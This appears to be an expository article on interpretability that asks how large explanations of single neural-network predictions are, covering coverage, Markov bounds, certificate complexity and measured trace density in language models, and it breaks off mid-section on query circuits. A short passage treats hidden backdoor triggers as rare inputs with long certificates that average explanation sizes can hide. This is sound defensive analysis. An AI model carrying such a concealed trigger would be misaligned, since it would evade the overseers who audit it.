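# Explaining Every Prediction: Small Average Explanations and the Inputs That Resist Them

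## What it means to explain a prediction, and to explain every one

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of the work concerns language models, which take in text and return a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The probabilities at one position in one text are a prediction, and so is an image classifier's label for one photograph. An explanation of a prediction, as used here, is a set of the model's parts, or of features of the input, that is enough to account for the output. Researchers often report that these sets are small on average, but an average doesn't show how much their size varies between inputs, or whether some inputs have no small explanation at all.

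### What a network divides into

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Since every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum, and an analyst can ask what each term contributed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name this additive structure as one reason transformers suit such analysis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

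The smallest ready-made part is the neuron, a single unit inside an MLP whose value is large on some inputs and near zero on others. Neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use features instead, which are directions in the model's internal activations that a method treats as one unit of meaning, such as "past tense" or "character names". To find features they train a sparse dictionary, which *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes as a learned set much larger than the width of the model, with only a few members active on any input. The main kinds are sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation out of features, and transcoders, which rebuild a block's output from its input. A token's L0 is the number of features active on it, though papers usually report L0 as an average over many tokens. The part that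 the active features fail to rebuild is called the residual, which is different from the residual stream.

We can also divide up a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims to split the weights into components that add up to the original model. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any given input.

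A circuit is a subset of the network, made up of parts of any of these kinds and the connections between them. Someone who proposes a circuit claims that it carries out a task or produces a prediction.

### Testing whether a set of parts is enough

Suppose someone claims that twelve parts of a model account for its prediction of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". We can test this by ablation, which means switching off parts of the model, running it again on the same text, and comparing the new output with the old. If the model still predicts "Paris" with all the other parts switched off, the twelve are sufficient. Switching off only the twelve tests whether they are necessary. A model may contain several sets of parts that are each sufficient to produce the answer, in which case no one set is necessary.

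Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both experiments on a 12-layer language model with 46,080 parts, counting each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as one. At the median, removing 13 parts changed the predicted token, and 8 parts were enough to produce it with everything else at that position set to zero. Eight parts drawn at random never produced it. These figures cover 115 of 150 sampled predictions. Oskin excluded the 12 percent on which the model gave the right token with every part at the position off, and the search failed on some others. The test changes parts at only one position, so the model still processes the rest of the text in full. Different sets of parts can also produce the same token. When Oskin started the search from a different place, the two resulting sets typically shared less than a third of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs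 had no parts in common.

"Switching off" a part means replacing its output with another value. Researchers use zero, the part's average output, or its output on some other input. The choice barely changed Oskin's results for removals, but it matters much more when nearly all the values at a position are replacements.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. It requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of supposedly idle parts is switched off, not only when all of them are switched off at once, because parts can cancel each other out. If two parts push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes everything together would count both as idle, even though removing just one changes the output.

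Most published scores pool many inputs. Barez and colleagues recommend a sufficiency score, which divides the model's average performance on a behaviour with only the chosen parts active by its average performance intact. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the size of a circuit as the smallest set of parts whose success rate over a collection of prompts clears a threshold. A prompt counts as a success if the output changes to match when the experimenter copies in those parts' values from another prompt. Two training runs of the same language model were 99 and 97 percent accurate on the same task, but at a 90 percent threshold the first needed one attention head and the second needed five, so behaviour is a poor guide to circuit size. A circuit that clears 90 percent may still fail on one prompt in ten, and a pooled score does not identify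 which prompts fail.

### Explanation size and coverage

Asking about single predictions takes a definition that refers to one input at a time. Write x for the input and ε for the largest error one is willing to accept. Then:

**S_ε(x)** is the smallest number of parts that, on their own, reproduce the model's output on x to within ε.

A common measure of an explanation's error for language models is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the probabilities that the full model and the explanation give each token. If the full model gives three tokens 70, 20 and 10 percent and the explanation gives them 60, 25 and 15, the distance is 0.10. It ranges from 0, for identical outputs, to 1.

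Now fix a size budget s, the largest explanation that a method or a reader will accept.

**C(s, ε)**, the coverage, is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, for which S_ε(x) ≤ s.

We can read both from the table below, which describes an invented model with 100 parts and assumes that explanations come in only five sizes. Each cell gives the lowest error that a set of that size can reach on that input.

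| Input | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts | 50 parts | 100 parts | S_0.10(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 | 20 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 100 |

Each row shows the smallest size that meets a fixed error limit. On input D the error first drops to 0.10 or below at 20 parts, so S_0.10(D) = 20. Each column shows how the error varies across inputs at a fixed size, and with 10 parts it ranges from 0.04 on A to 0.60 on E. Both readings give the same coverage, because an input has an acceptable explanation within the size budget exactly when the best set of that size is accurate enough. Three of the five inputs pass at 10 parts, so C(10, 0.10) is 60 percent. Doubling the budget to 20 parts adds D and raises coverage to 80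 percent. Increasing it to 50 parts adds nothing, since the error on E, a tail input, stays above 0.10 until the explanation is the whole model. Tightening the error limit to 0.05 cuts coverage at 10 parts from 60 percent to 20 percent, so a coverage figure means little unless the size budget and error limit are given with it.

Methods differ in what they hold fixed. A sparse dictionary that allows exactly 50 features per token gives every token an explanation of the same size, so a difficult token has a large error. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes an error threshold. It treats a prediction as the product of a graph of connections and counts how many must stay for the output to match within that threshold, so a difficult prediction needs more connections. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), a later paper by the same team, measures both the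 error at a fixed number of connections and the number of connections needed to recover a fixed amount of the output.

The definition requires the smallest explanation, but researchers usually can't be sure they have found it. For a text of 100 tokens, the graph of a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about five million connections, far too many to try every subset. Researchers use heuristic searches instead, and Oskin states explicitly that the resulting sizes are upper bounds. Even pruning until no single part can be removed doesn't guarantee the smallest explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a toy circuit of three parts that breaks if any one is removed, yet still works if two particular parts are removed together. The search would stop at three parts even though one is enough. A large measured size may therefore reflect a difficult input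 or a weak search, and the size alone doesn't show which.

### Three meanings of "every"

The developers of Steerling-8B, a language model, say that it can explain every token it produces. Such a claim can mean only that the method returns something for every input, with no condition on the explanation's size or error. It can also mean that the explanation is always faithful, within a stated error. In the notation above, this is C(N, ε) = 100 percent, where N is the number of parts in the whole model. Or it can mean that the explanation is always both faithful and small, which is C(s, ε) = 100 percent for some s far below N.

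*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, lists these as separate requirements, which it calls coverage, fidelity and parsimony. Its "coverage" requires only that every case gets an explanation, so it is much weaker than C(s, ε). Even so, only 2 of the review's 41 groups of metrics address coverage, compared with 18 that directly address fidelity.

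Returning the entire model for every input is a method nobody would want, but it shows how the readings differ. It always produces an explanation, and that explanation is perfectly faithful because it leaves nothing out. In the toy table, this is the 100-part column, where coverage is complete. Only the requirement that explanations be small rules this method out, and then only if the parts are themselves simple. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any model can be written as a "trivial causal model" with a single hidden variable. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly warn that one could call a whole network one big component and declare the work done, which would make the explanation size 1 on every input.

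For explanations made of pieces of the input, the equivalent trick is to return the whole input. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that this always works for inputs of a fixed size, such as images of one resolution. (Computer scientists call a set of input values that determines the output a certificate.) It can fail for text if an explanation is sufficient only when every input containing it gets the same label. For example, the review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the full text of the first review is not a sufficient explanation of its label. On some tasks, therefore, no method that gives explanations of this kind can be faithful on every input, however large its explanations are allowed to be.

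### Three different tails

In this literature, "tail" can refer to three things, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. The tail that matters for coverage is the set of inputs, such as E, whose explanations are far larger or far less faithful than most.

A single explanation can also include many small contributions. In Oskin's model, a median of 53 parts supplied 90 percent of the net push towards the predicted token. Counting each push by its absolute size, so that pushes for and against the token no longer cancel, raised the median to 23,971 parts on the same predictions. Because these figures are medians, they show that ordinary predictions involve many small, largely cancelling terms, not that some inputs are harder to explain than others.

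For each prediction, a language model gives some probability, usually tiny, to tens of thousands of tokens. The unlikely tokens barely affect total variation distance, but they can have a larger effect on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of error, because it depends on ratios of probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a thousand under the full model and one in a million under the explanation adds about 0.0005 to the total variation distance and about 0.007 to the KL divergence. The KL contribution grows without limit as the explanation's probability approaches zero. Kervadec and colleagues chose total variation because tokens that the model would almost never produce can make an input look badly explained under KL.

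### Where the wish to cover every input comes from

Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that looking inside a model is most needed for jobs such as proving absence and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs already tried. Both involve claims about all inputs, so explaining most inputs well is not enough to establish either. Barez and colleagues also warn that analysts may wrongly judge a model safe because they have studied certain circuits, when the dangerous behaviour lies in a region that nobody has explored.

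But an explanation must also be small enough to understand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, observes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand, while a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs. Weight decomposition aims to avoid both problems, with only a few components needed on any particular input. But Bushnaq and colleagues train for this with a penalty averaged over the tokens in a batch, which can be low even when some of those tokens need a great many components.

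## Why a small average can hide large explanations

Suppose a method explains 98 percent of a model's predictions with 20 parts each and needs 5,000 parts for each of the other 2 percent. The mean explanation size is 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 119.6 parts, although no explanation is close to that size. The median and the 95th percentile are both 20 parts, so neither reflects the larger explanations. Yet the larger explanations account for 100 of the 119.6 parts in the mean, or about 84 percent of what someone would have to read to get through every explanation.

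A method that needs 119 parts for 40 percent of predictions and 120 parts for the rest has the same mean as the lopsided method. With a size budget of 100 parts, the even method covers no predictions, while the lopsided one covers 98 percent. With a budget of 200 parts, the even method covers every prediction, and the lopsided one still covers 98 percent.

The rarer large explanations are, the less they affect the mean. If one prediction in 10,000 needs an explanation with 5,000 parts and all the others need one with 20, the mean is about 20.5 parts. A random sample of 1,000 predictions has a 90 percent chance of containing no large explanation.

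### How much a mean guarantees

Because sizes can't be negative, the mean does put some limit on the tail. Call the mean m, pick any size t above zero, and let p be the share of inputs whose explanations have at least t parts. Those inputs alone add at least p × t to the mean, and the other inputs can't bring it down again, so m is at least p × t. Dividing by t gives Markov's inequality:

**p ≤ m / t**

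With a mean of 119.6, at most 12 percent of inputs can need 1,000 parts or more, and at most 2.4 percent can need 5,000 or more. For sizes below the mean, the bound is above 100 percent, so it gives no information. The coverage C(s, ε) is at least 1 − m/s, where m is the mean. Someone who knows only the mean must therefore accept explanations of up to 11,960 parts, a hundred times the mean, to be sure of covering 99 percent of inputs.

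The mean alone gives no better bound. If a share m/t of inputs needs exactly t parts and the rest need none, the mean is m and the bound is exact. Knowing that no explanation in the opening example has fewer than 20 parts tightens the bound, because 20 can then be subtracted from both the mean and the threshold. This gives 99.6 / 4,980, or exactly the true 2 percent. The standard deviation would also indicate that some explanations are very large, since it is 697 parts, almost six times the mean.

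### Functions with and without a tail

We would have to measure a real model's explanations to know whether they are this lopsided, but some functions are simple enough to work out exactly. The examples here use certificates, which are sets of input values that determine an output, so we count input values instead of parts of a model. Li, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Average-Case Deterministic Query Complexity of Boolean Functions with Fixed Weight*, average the size of each input's smallest certificate over all inputs, weighted equally.

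The AND of n bits is 1 if every bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. If an input contains a 0, that bit alone determines the output, so the certificate has size 1. The certificate for the all-ones input must contain all n bits, because the output would be 0 if any omitted bit were 0. With 20 bits, one of the 1,048,576 inputs needs a certificate of size 20 and the rest need size 1, so the average size is about 1.00002.

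Parity is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Flipping any single bit changes the output, so every input needs all n bits in its explanation. Majority, for odd n, is the value that more than half of the bits have. Fixing (n + 1)/2 bits that agree determines the output and fixing fewer doesn't, so every input needs exactly (n + 1)/2. For each function, all inputs need equally large explanations, so there is no tail.

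AND is an extreme case because it outputs 1 on only one input, but a more balanced function can also have a tail of large explanations. Li and colleagues analyse a penalty shoot-out in which two teams take one kick each per round. The match ends when one team scores and the other misses in the same round, and an extra kick decides it if all n rounds are tied. If every kick is equally likely to score or miss, each team wins half the time. A spectator sees fewer than four kicks on average but may have to watch all 2n + 1.

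A certificate can leave out some of the kicks taken, because one kick from a tied round is enough to show that the team that lost the match didn't win that round. A match won in round i therefore has a certificate of i + 1 kicks, one from each earlier round and both from the last. Half of all matches need 2 kicks, a quarter need 3, an eighth need 4, and so on, so larger certificates become gradually rarer, whereas for AND the size jumps from 1 to n.

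| Function | Certificate size on most inputs | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of n bits | 1 | n | 1 + (n − 1)/2ⁿ |
| Parity of n bits | n | n | n |
| Majority of n bits, n odd | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |
| Shoot-out of n rounds | 2 or 3 | n + 1 | 3 − 2/2ⁿ |

Li and colleagues prove that for almost every function that outputs 1 on half of its n-bit inputs, even the smallest certificate for any input includes nearly all n bits. The number of bits it leaves out grows only logarithmically with n. A trained network is not a random function, so this result doesn't predict how large its explanations will be. But it does mean that any small explanations researchers find reflect some structure in what the model has learned.

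AND can also represent a hidden trigger, a rare combination of conditions that changes how a model behaves. Safety researchers worry about such triggers because they set off behaviour the model never otherwise shows. The one input that fires the trigger has the longest certificate. If a function always outputs 0, you can know its output without reading any bits. Changing its output to 1 on the all-ones input turns it into AND. In the worst case you must then check all n bits, but the average stays below 2. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, changing a function on one input can raise the worst case by an amount proportional to n, but moves the average by at most a constant.

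Some triggers work differently. If a model misbehaves whenever any one of n positions contains a special token, that token is a certificate of size 1 for the misbehaviour. Ordinary inputs, on which the model doesn't misbehave, then have certificates of size n.

### Allowing a few exceptions

An exact certificate must hold without exception, so it can need extra conditions to cover cases that rarely occur. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with an invented loan application. Guaranteeing approval might take six conditions, but of the applicants who meet just two of them, on income and debt, 2 percent might get a different decision. Many researchers therefore accept a set of features if the output stays the same with a stated probability when the other features take random values.

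Allowing a small chance of error can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, the first with a weight of 1,000 and the others with a weight of 1. The model outputs 1 if the weights of the features that are on add up to at least 1,250. When every feature is on, an exact explanation needs 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But the first feature alone is enough with a probability above 0.999999, since about half of the other 999 will be on by chance.

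Conversely, Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, even for linear models, requiring a slightly higher probability can multiply the size of the smallest explanation by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

Allowing exceptions shrinks explanations for some functions but not others. For the majority of 1,001 bits, an exact certificate needs 501 bits, but about 51 that agree are enough to predict the output with 95 percent probability. For parity, leaving out a single bit makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any threshold above 50 percent still requires every bit. The all-ones input to AND is rare, but it also needs all n bits at any threshold above 50 percent, because leaving one bit random makes the output 1 only half the time.

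### A guarantee for most inputs

If the average certificate is small, most inputs have small certificates, and an algorithm can find them efficiently. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) proves this for any model with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, as long as the user can run the model on inputs of their choice. The user sets ε, the largest share of exceptions a certificate may have, and δ, the share of uniformly random inputs on which the algorithm may fail. For the other inputs, the algorithm returns a certificate whose size is at most polynomial in the average certificate size, 1/ε and 1/δ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features.

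The proof starts with Markov's inequality, which implies that if the average certificate size is k, at most a fraction ε³/30 of inputs have certificates larger than 30k/ε³. A theorem by Clifford Smyth then shows that a single decision tree, a flow chart that checks one feature at a time, can replace all these separate certificates. The tree gives a different answer from the model on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and it checks at most on the order of k²/ε⁹ features for any input.

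The algorithm uses a different, deeper tree. This tree may be too large to build, so the algorithm follows only the path that the given input takes. At each step it picks the feature that, once known, makes the output least sensitive to random changes in the other features. The features along the path form the proposed certificate. The algorithm then tests the model on random inputs that match the given one on those features, and returns nothing if too many of them get a different output.

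The theorem places no requirement on the remaining share δ of inputs. For example, a decision tree that outputs 0 without reading any bits agrees with the 20-bit AND on all but one of 1,048,576 inputs. A method based on this tree can therefore meet the guarantee with δ set to one in a million and still have no explanation for the only input on which AND outputs 1. A small enough δ would cover that input, but the permitted explanation size grows with 1/δ and soon exceeds the length of the input.

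The bounds are loose. With k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression k²/ε⁹ is a billion, so the theorem describes how explanation size grows but doesn't guarantee an explanation short enough to read. Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform distribution is another limitation. Real texts don't resemble strings of random bits, and an input that is very rare under one distribution may be common under another.

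### Why single inputs are harder than averages

Blanc and colleagues get an efficient algorithm partly by allowing it to fail on some inputs. Finding the smallest explanation for any given input is much harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) analyzes this problem for classifiers built from ReLU units, a standard kind of artificial neuron. If the features outside the explanation take fixed baseline values, the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of features. The problem is harder still if the output must stay the same for all values of those features, or with a stated probability, because then even checking a proposed explanation is difficult.

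Getting reliably close to the smallest explanation is also hard. Koriche and colleagues summarise earlier results on neural networks with d input features. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than not searching.

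A small explanation is easier to find when one set of features serves a whole data set and only has to be sufficient on average. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) compare this kind of explanation with explanations of one prediction in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For neural networks with independent features, an efficient algorithm can find an averaged explanation within a constant factor of the smallest, as long as the data set is fixed. For one prediction, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

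The difference arises because adding a feature can worsen the explanation of a single prediction but never the averaged explanation. Subercaseaux and colleagues give a five-feature example in which the output has probability 1/2 given one feature's value. Adding a second feature lowers this to 3/8, because its value counts against the output. An algorithm that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore go wrong on a single input.

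Koriche and colleagues do prove a bound for every input, using explanations that are weighted sums of at most k features. It limits how often the model gives a different output on inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The bound is a multiple of the weighted sum's error in predicting the model's outputs around the given input. With five features, the multiple is 32 if those outputs come from all possible inputs equally, and about 1.3 if they come mostly from close neighbours. But on an input where no small weighted sum fits the model well, both that error and the rate of different outputs can be large.

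A limit on the largest certificate is more useful than a small average because it can help find a certificate for every input. In a monotone function, switching a bit from 0 to 1 never turns the output from 1 to 0. If no input to such a function needs more than k bits, an algorithm in *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) finds a certificate of size k for any input after running the function on the order of k⁸ log n times. Without that limit, even a short certificate can be very hard to find. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) describes cases where the search takes at least half as many runs as there are sets of k bits, or about 38 million runs for 5 bits out of 100.

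A search can fail on much simpler functions too. Blanc, Lange and Tan consider one that depends only on whether two particular features differ. Every input has a certificate of size 2. But neither feature helps without the other, so a greedy search that adds whichever feature helps most may add all the irrelevant ones first.

### Short codes and rare cases

A counting argument suggests that some long explanations are unavoidable. There is one binary string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so there are 2ᵏ − 1 strings shorter than k bits. Any set of 2ᵏ different descriptions must therefore include at least one that is k bits or longer.

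Suppose that 98 percent of cases are identical and the other 2 percent are spread evenly over 2²⁰ different kinds. A code can write the common case as 0 and each rare kind as a 1 followed by 20 bits. The average length is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 21 = 1.4 bits, although every rare kind takes 21. Another code wouldn't help much, because more than half of the rare kinds need at least 19 bits under any code. Giving the short strings to the common cases and the long ones to the rest keeps the average low.

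This reasoning applies to explanations only if small explanations are scarce and different inputs need different ones, and neither is guaranteed. Oskin's language model has 46,080 parts, which form about 5 × 10³² sets of eight, so a shortage of small sets would not force anyone to use larger ones. Many inputs can also share one explanation. For example, "the first bit is 0" explains the output of AND on half of all inputs. Twenty such explanations, one for each bit, cover every input to the 20-bit AND except the one that is all 1s.

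A certificate of s bits fits 1/2ˢ of all possible inputs, so each extra bit halves the number of inputs it fits. Long certificates therefore apply to few inputs, much as long codewords are used for rare cases. But a rare input need not have a long certificate. Every input to the 20-bit AND has the same probability, about one in a million, yet all except the all-ones input share a one-bit certificate with about half a million others. The all-ones input needs all 20 bits because changing any one of them changes the output.

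Training for a low average explanation size favors units that capture common patterns, because they lower the average more than units that capture rare ones. Similarly, a code with a low average length gives shorter codewords to common messages. This is a reason to expect a tail of large explanations in measurements of real models, but the counting argument doesn't prove that there is one.

### When a long list has a short description

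A long explanation can still be easy to understand. The certificate for the all-ones input to AND lists n bits, but "all the bits are 1" describes it in five words, however large n is. An explanation's size also depends on which parts we count. A network can compute AND with a single neuron that adds up the bits and switches on only if the total is n. If we count neurons instead of bits, the explanation for this network has size 1 on every input, including the all-ones input.

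Other measures of complexity can separate functions that look equally bad by size. A decision tree for AND or parity must check all n bits in the worst case. The tree for AND is a single chain that stops at the first 0, so for 20 bits it has 21 leaves, while the tree for parity splits at every bit and has 1,048,576. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (Dahiya and Mahajan, 2022) studies a measure called rank, which increases only where two branches of equal rank meet. Rank is 1 for AND and n for parity. But parity can be explained in one sentence if the explanation can use counting, so how difficult a function looks also depends on the language of the explanation.

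A richer language can also convey more with the same number of features. In another invented example from Koriche and colleagues, a bank sets a customer's interest rate at 8 percent because low debt takes off 3 points and a short credit history adds 11. A plain list of the two features would be the same size, but it wouldn't show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

But a short description is possible only if the parts have something in common. There are about 2¹⁵⁸ possible triggers made of 20 bits out of 1,000, each with a required value. By the counting argument, in any language fixed beforehand, only about one in a thousand of these triggers can have a description shorter than 148 bits. "All the trigger bits are present" is shorter because it leaves out which bits they are, so a reader who doesn't already know still needs the list.

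The same uncertainty applies to a 5,000-part explanation. It might consist of one simple operation repeated 5,000 times or of 5,000 unrelated contributions, and the count alone can't distinguish the two. Even the 20-part explanations in the opening example could be too much to take in without some pattern to organise them. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting elements at once.

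## How explanation size varies between inputs to language models

In some models, most predictions may not have small explanations. Kervadec and colleagues measured 13 language models in *Sparse or Dense?* and found that a typical prediction needed a large share of the model's connections, and that this share varied widely between inputs. The same team later used a better search and found far smaller explanations of the most likely next token, but not of the model's full output.

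### Tracing a prediction back from the output

In the team's graph, each node is the model's vector for one token at one depth, and each connection adds something to a node. A connection can bring information from an earlier token through one attention head, apply an MLP, or pass the vector on unchanged. More than 99 percent of the connections are attention, because every head links each token to all earlier tokens.

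The search starts at the final vector, from which the model computes its prediction, and works backwards. It keeps every connection into that vector whose contribution, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the numbers it carries, is above a threshold. It then repeats this at the nodes those connections came from, and all the connections it keeps form a trace. Depending on how high the threshold is, the trace includes anywhere from nearly all connections to only a few, so the team tried 15 thresholds on each input.

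The researchers test a trace by setting every other connection to zero and measuring the total variation distance between the resulting output and the full model's. Plotting this error against the share of connections in the trace gives a curve for each input, and the area under the curve is the input's density. A density near 0 means that a few connections reproduce the prediction, while a density near 1 means that the error stays high until the trace includes almost every connection.

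Density summarises the whole curve, so it differs from explanation size at a fixed error limit. The three inputs below are invented.

| Input | Error with 0% of connections | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Density | Share needed for error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| H | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 | 100% |

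F and G have the same density, but G meets the limit with fewer connections. H has the lowest density because a quarter of its connections remove most of the error, but it needs the whole graph to remove the rest. We therefore can't work out coverage from densities alone.

### The typical prediction is not sparse

The 13 models have between 0.5 billion and 13 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. The inputs were 5,000 text fragments, averaging 20 words each, from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

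On average, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the traces grew, and no small core of connections suddenly restored the prediction. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, reducing it to 0.10 takes 90 percent of the graph. For the model OLMo2-7B, traces with 30 percent of the connections recovered at most the top 20 percent of the probability, which is enough to produce the most likely token but little else.

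Kervadec and colleagues illustrate the range with three inputs to OLMo2-7B. For the low-density input, a small trace reproduces the prediction almost perfectly. The middle input, with a density of 0.5, is a sentence about a critic who found some music "downright painful", cut off after the words "moody, atmospheric". The high-density input, at 0.8, is a sentence on the history of mathematics in economics followed by the word "Then", and reproducing its prediction takes nearly the whole graph. Many more continuations are plausible after "Then" than after "moody, atmospheric", so open-ended predictions may be denser, but three hand-picked examples can't test that.

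Across all the fragments, each model's densities roughly formed a bell curve around the middle values. The mean therefore describes a typical input fairly well, unlike in the lopsided example. But a typical explanation is too large to read, so limiting explanations to a readable size would exclude most predictions. Raising the limit would add inputs gradually, with no clear line between an easy group and a hard one.

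### Rare words, uncertainty and context

Inputs that were dense for one model tended to be dense for others. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.48, so one model's ordering of the inputs accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in another's. The text itself therefore partly determines how dense a prediction is, but most of the variation has other causes.

The model's uncertainty explains little of the variation in density. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Its correlation with density ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 across models, so it accounts for at most 8 percent of the variation.

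To study single words, Kervadec and colleagues had five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters continue 660 prompts from fiction, news and Wikipedia. They fitted a statistical model to predict each generated word's density from its frequency in English and its position in the text. Rarer words had denser computations in all five language models. Density also fell as the text grew longer in three of them, and changed little in the other two.

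Both findings could partly reflect how the team measured density. They gave each word the density of its densest token, and rare words tend to split into more tokens, which gives them more chances of a high value. The team's later paper, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, avoids this problem by using the frequency of the single token to which the model assigns the highest probability. Kervadec and colleagues still found correlations between −0.22 and −0.45 in ten models, so the link with rare words doesn't depend on how words split.

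The effect of context is less certain because density measures the share of connections an explanation uses rather than the number. A text twice as long has about four times as many attention connections. If an explanation uses the same number of them in both texts, its density falls to about a quarter in the longer one, even though the explanation is no smaller.

The link with rare words also suggests a reason to distrust some small explanations. Kervadec and colleagues think small traces capture little more than shallow statistics, such as how common each token is. A model with most of its connections set to zero might then output a common word such as "the" by default, and an input whose correct prediction was "the" would seem to have a very small explanation. Oskin excluded such predictions.

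### A better search finds much smaller traces

A large vector may have little effect on the output, because later layers may not use it or another vector may cancel it, and a small vector can change the output. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge in the first paper that the connections with the largest magnitudes are often not enough to reproduce the output, and that a better method could lower their densities.

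The method in the later paper still ranks connections by magnitude, but it compares each one only with the others that feed the same node. The first method applied one threshold to the whole graph, so a layer whose vectors were all large could fill the trace with connections that made little difference there. The new search repeatedly adds the highest-scoring available connection until the trace reaches a chosen size. The team tested it on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikitext passages averaging 40 words.

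In the second study, about 0.1 percent of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token, and 1 percent recovered the top 40 to 60 percent of the probability. For OLMo2-7B, which is in both studies, the first search had needed about 30 percent to recover the most likely token, a share 300 times as large. The second study's passages were twice as long, which might account for a factor of four. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the search method.

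The first paper greatly overstated how much of a model is needed to produce the top token. Its finding about the full output holds up better. Once a trace has recovered the top 10 percent of the probability, each further equal increase in recovered probability multiplies the number of connections by about the same factor. Getting beyond 60 percent takes traces ten times as large. Even the small traces are long for a human reader. In a graph with five million connections, a trace containing 0.1 percent of them has 5,000, and one containing 1 percent has 50,000.

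At 0.1 percent of the graph, the traces for two random inputs typically shared about half of the components (such as a particular head in a particular layer) that appeared in either trace. A reader might therefore need to study the shared components only once, but because they appear in both traces, they can't explain why the two inputs get different predictions.

Under the new search, very small traces still reproduced the model's output almost perfectly when it was confident, while uncertain predictions needed much larger traces to reach the same error. The correlation between trace size and entropy remained modest, at 0.22 on average. Kervadec and colleagues report typical trace sizes and correlations, but not the share of inputs that meet an error limit at each size, so the better method's coverage is unknown. Measuring coverage takes a lot of computing time. For a model with 13 billion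 parameters, testing 26 trace sizes on 5,000 passages takes about 66 days on one graphics processor.

### Explaining the answer to one exam question

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for a circuit that explains a model's answer to a single question. Many of their questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They chose nine of the subjects on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the one they studied, scored at least 95 percent.

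For each question, they make a corrupted version that keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" They then estimate how much the model's answer would change if each connection carried its value from the corrupted version, and build a circuit from the highest-scoring connections. The circuit therefore explains what difference the question makes, but not necessarily anything the model can work out from the options alone.

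Their fidelity measure, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), uses the model's preference for the correct option, which is its score for that option minus the average score for the wrong ones. Write L for this preference. Then:

**NDF = 1 − min(|L_full − L_circuit| / |L_full − L_corrupted|, 1)**

Suppose the full model's preference is 0.9 with the question and 0.4 with the corrupted version. A circuit with a preference of 0.7 falls short of the full model by 0.2, which is 40 percent of the 0.5 difference between the two, so its NDF is 0.6. A circuit with a preference of 1.1 would get the same score, because overshooting lowers the score as much as undershooting.

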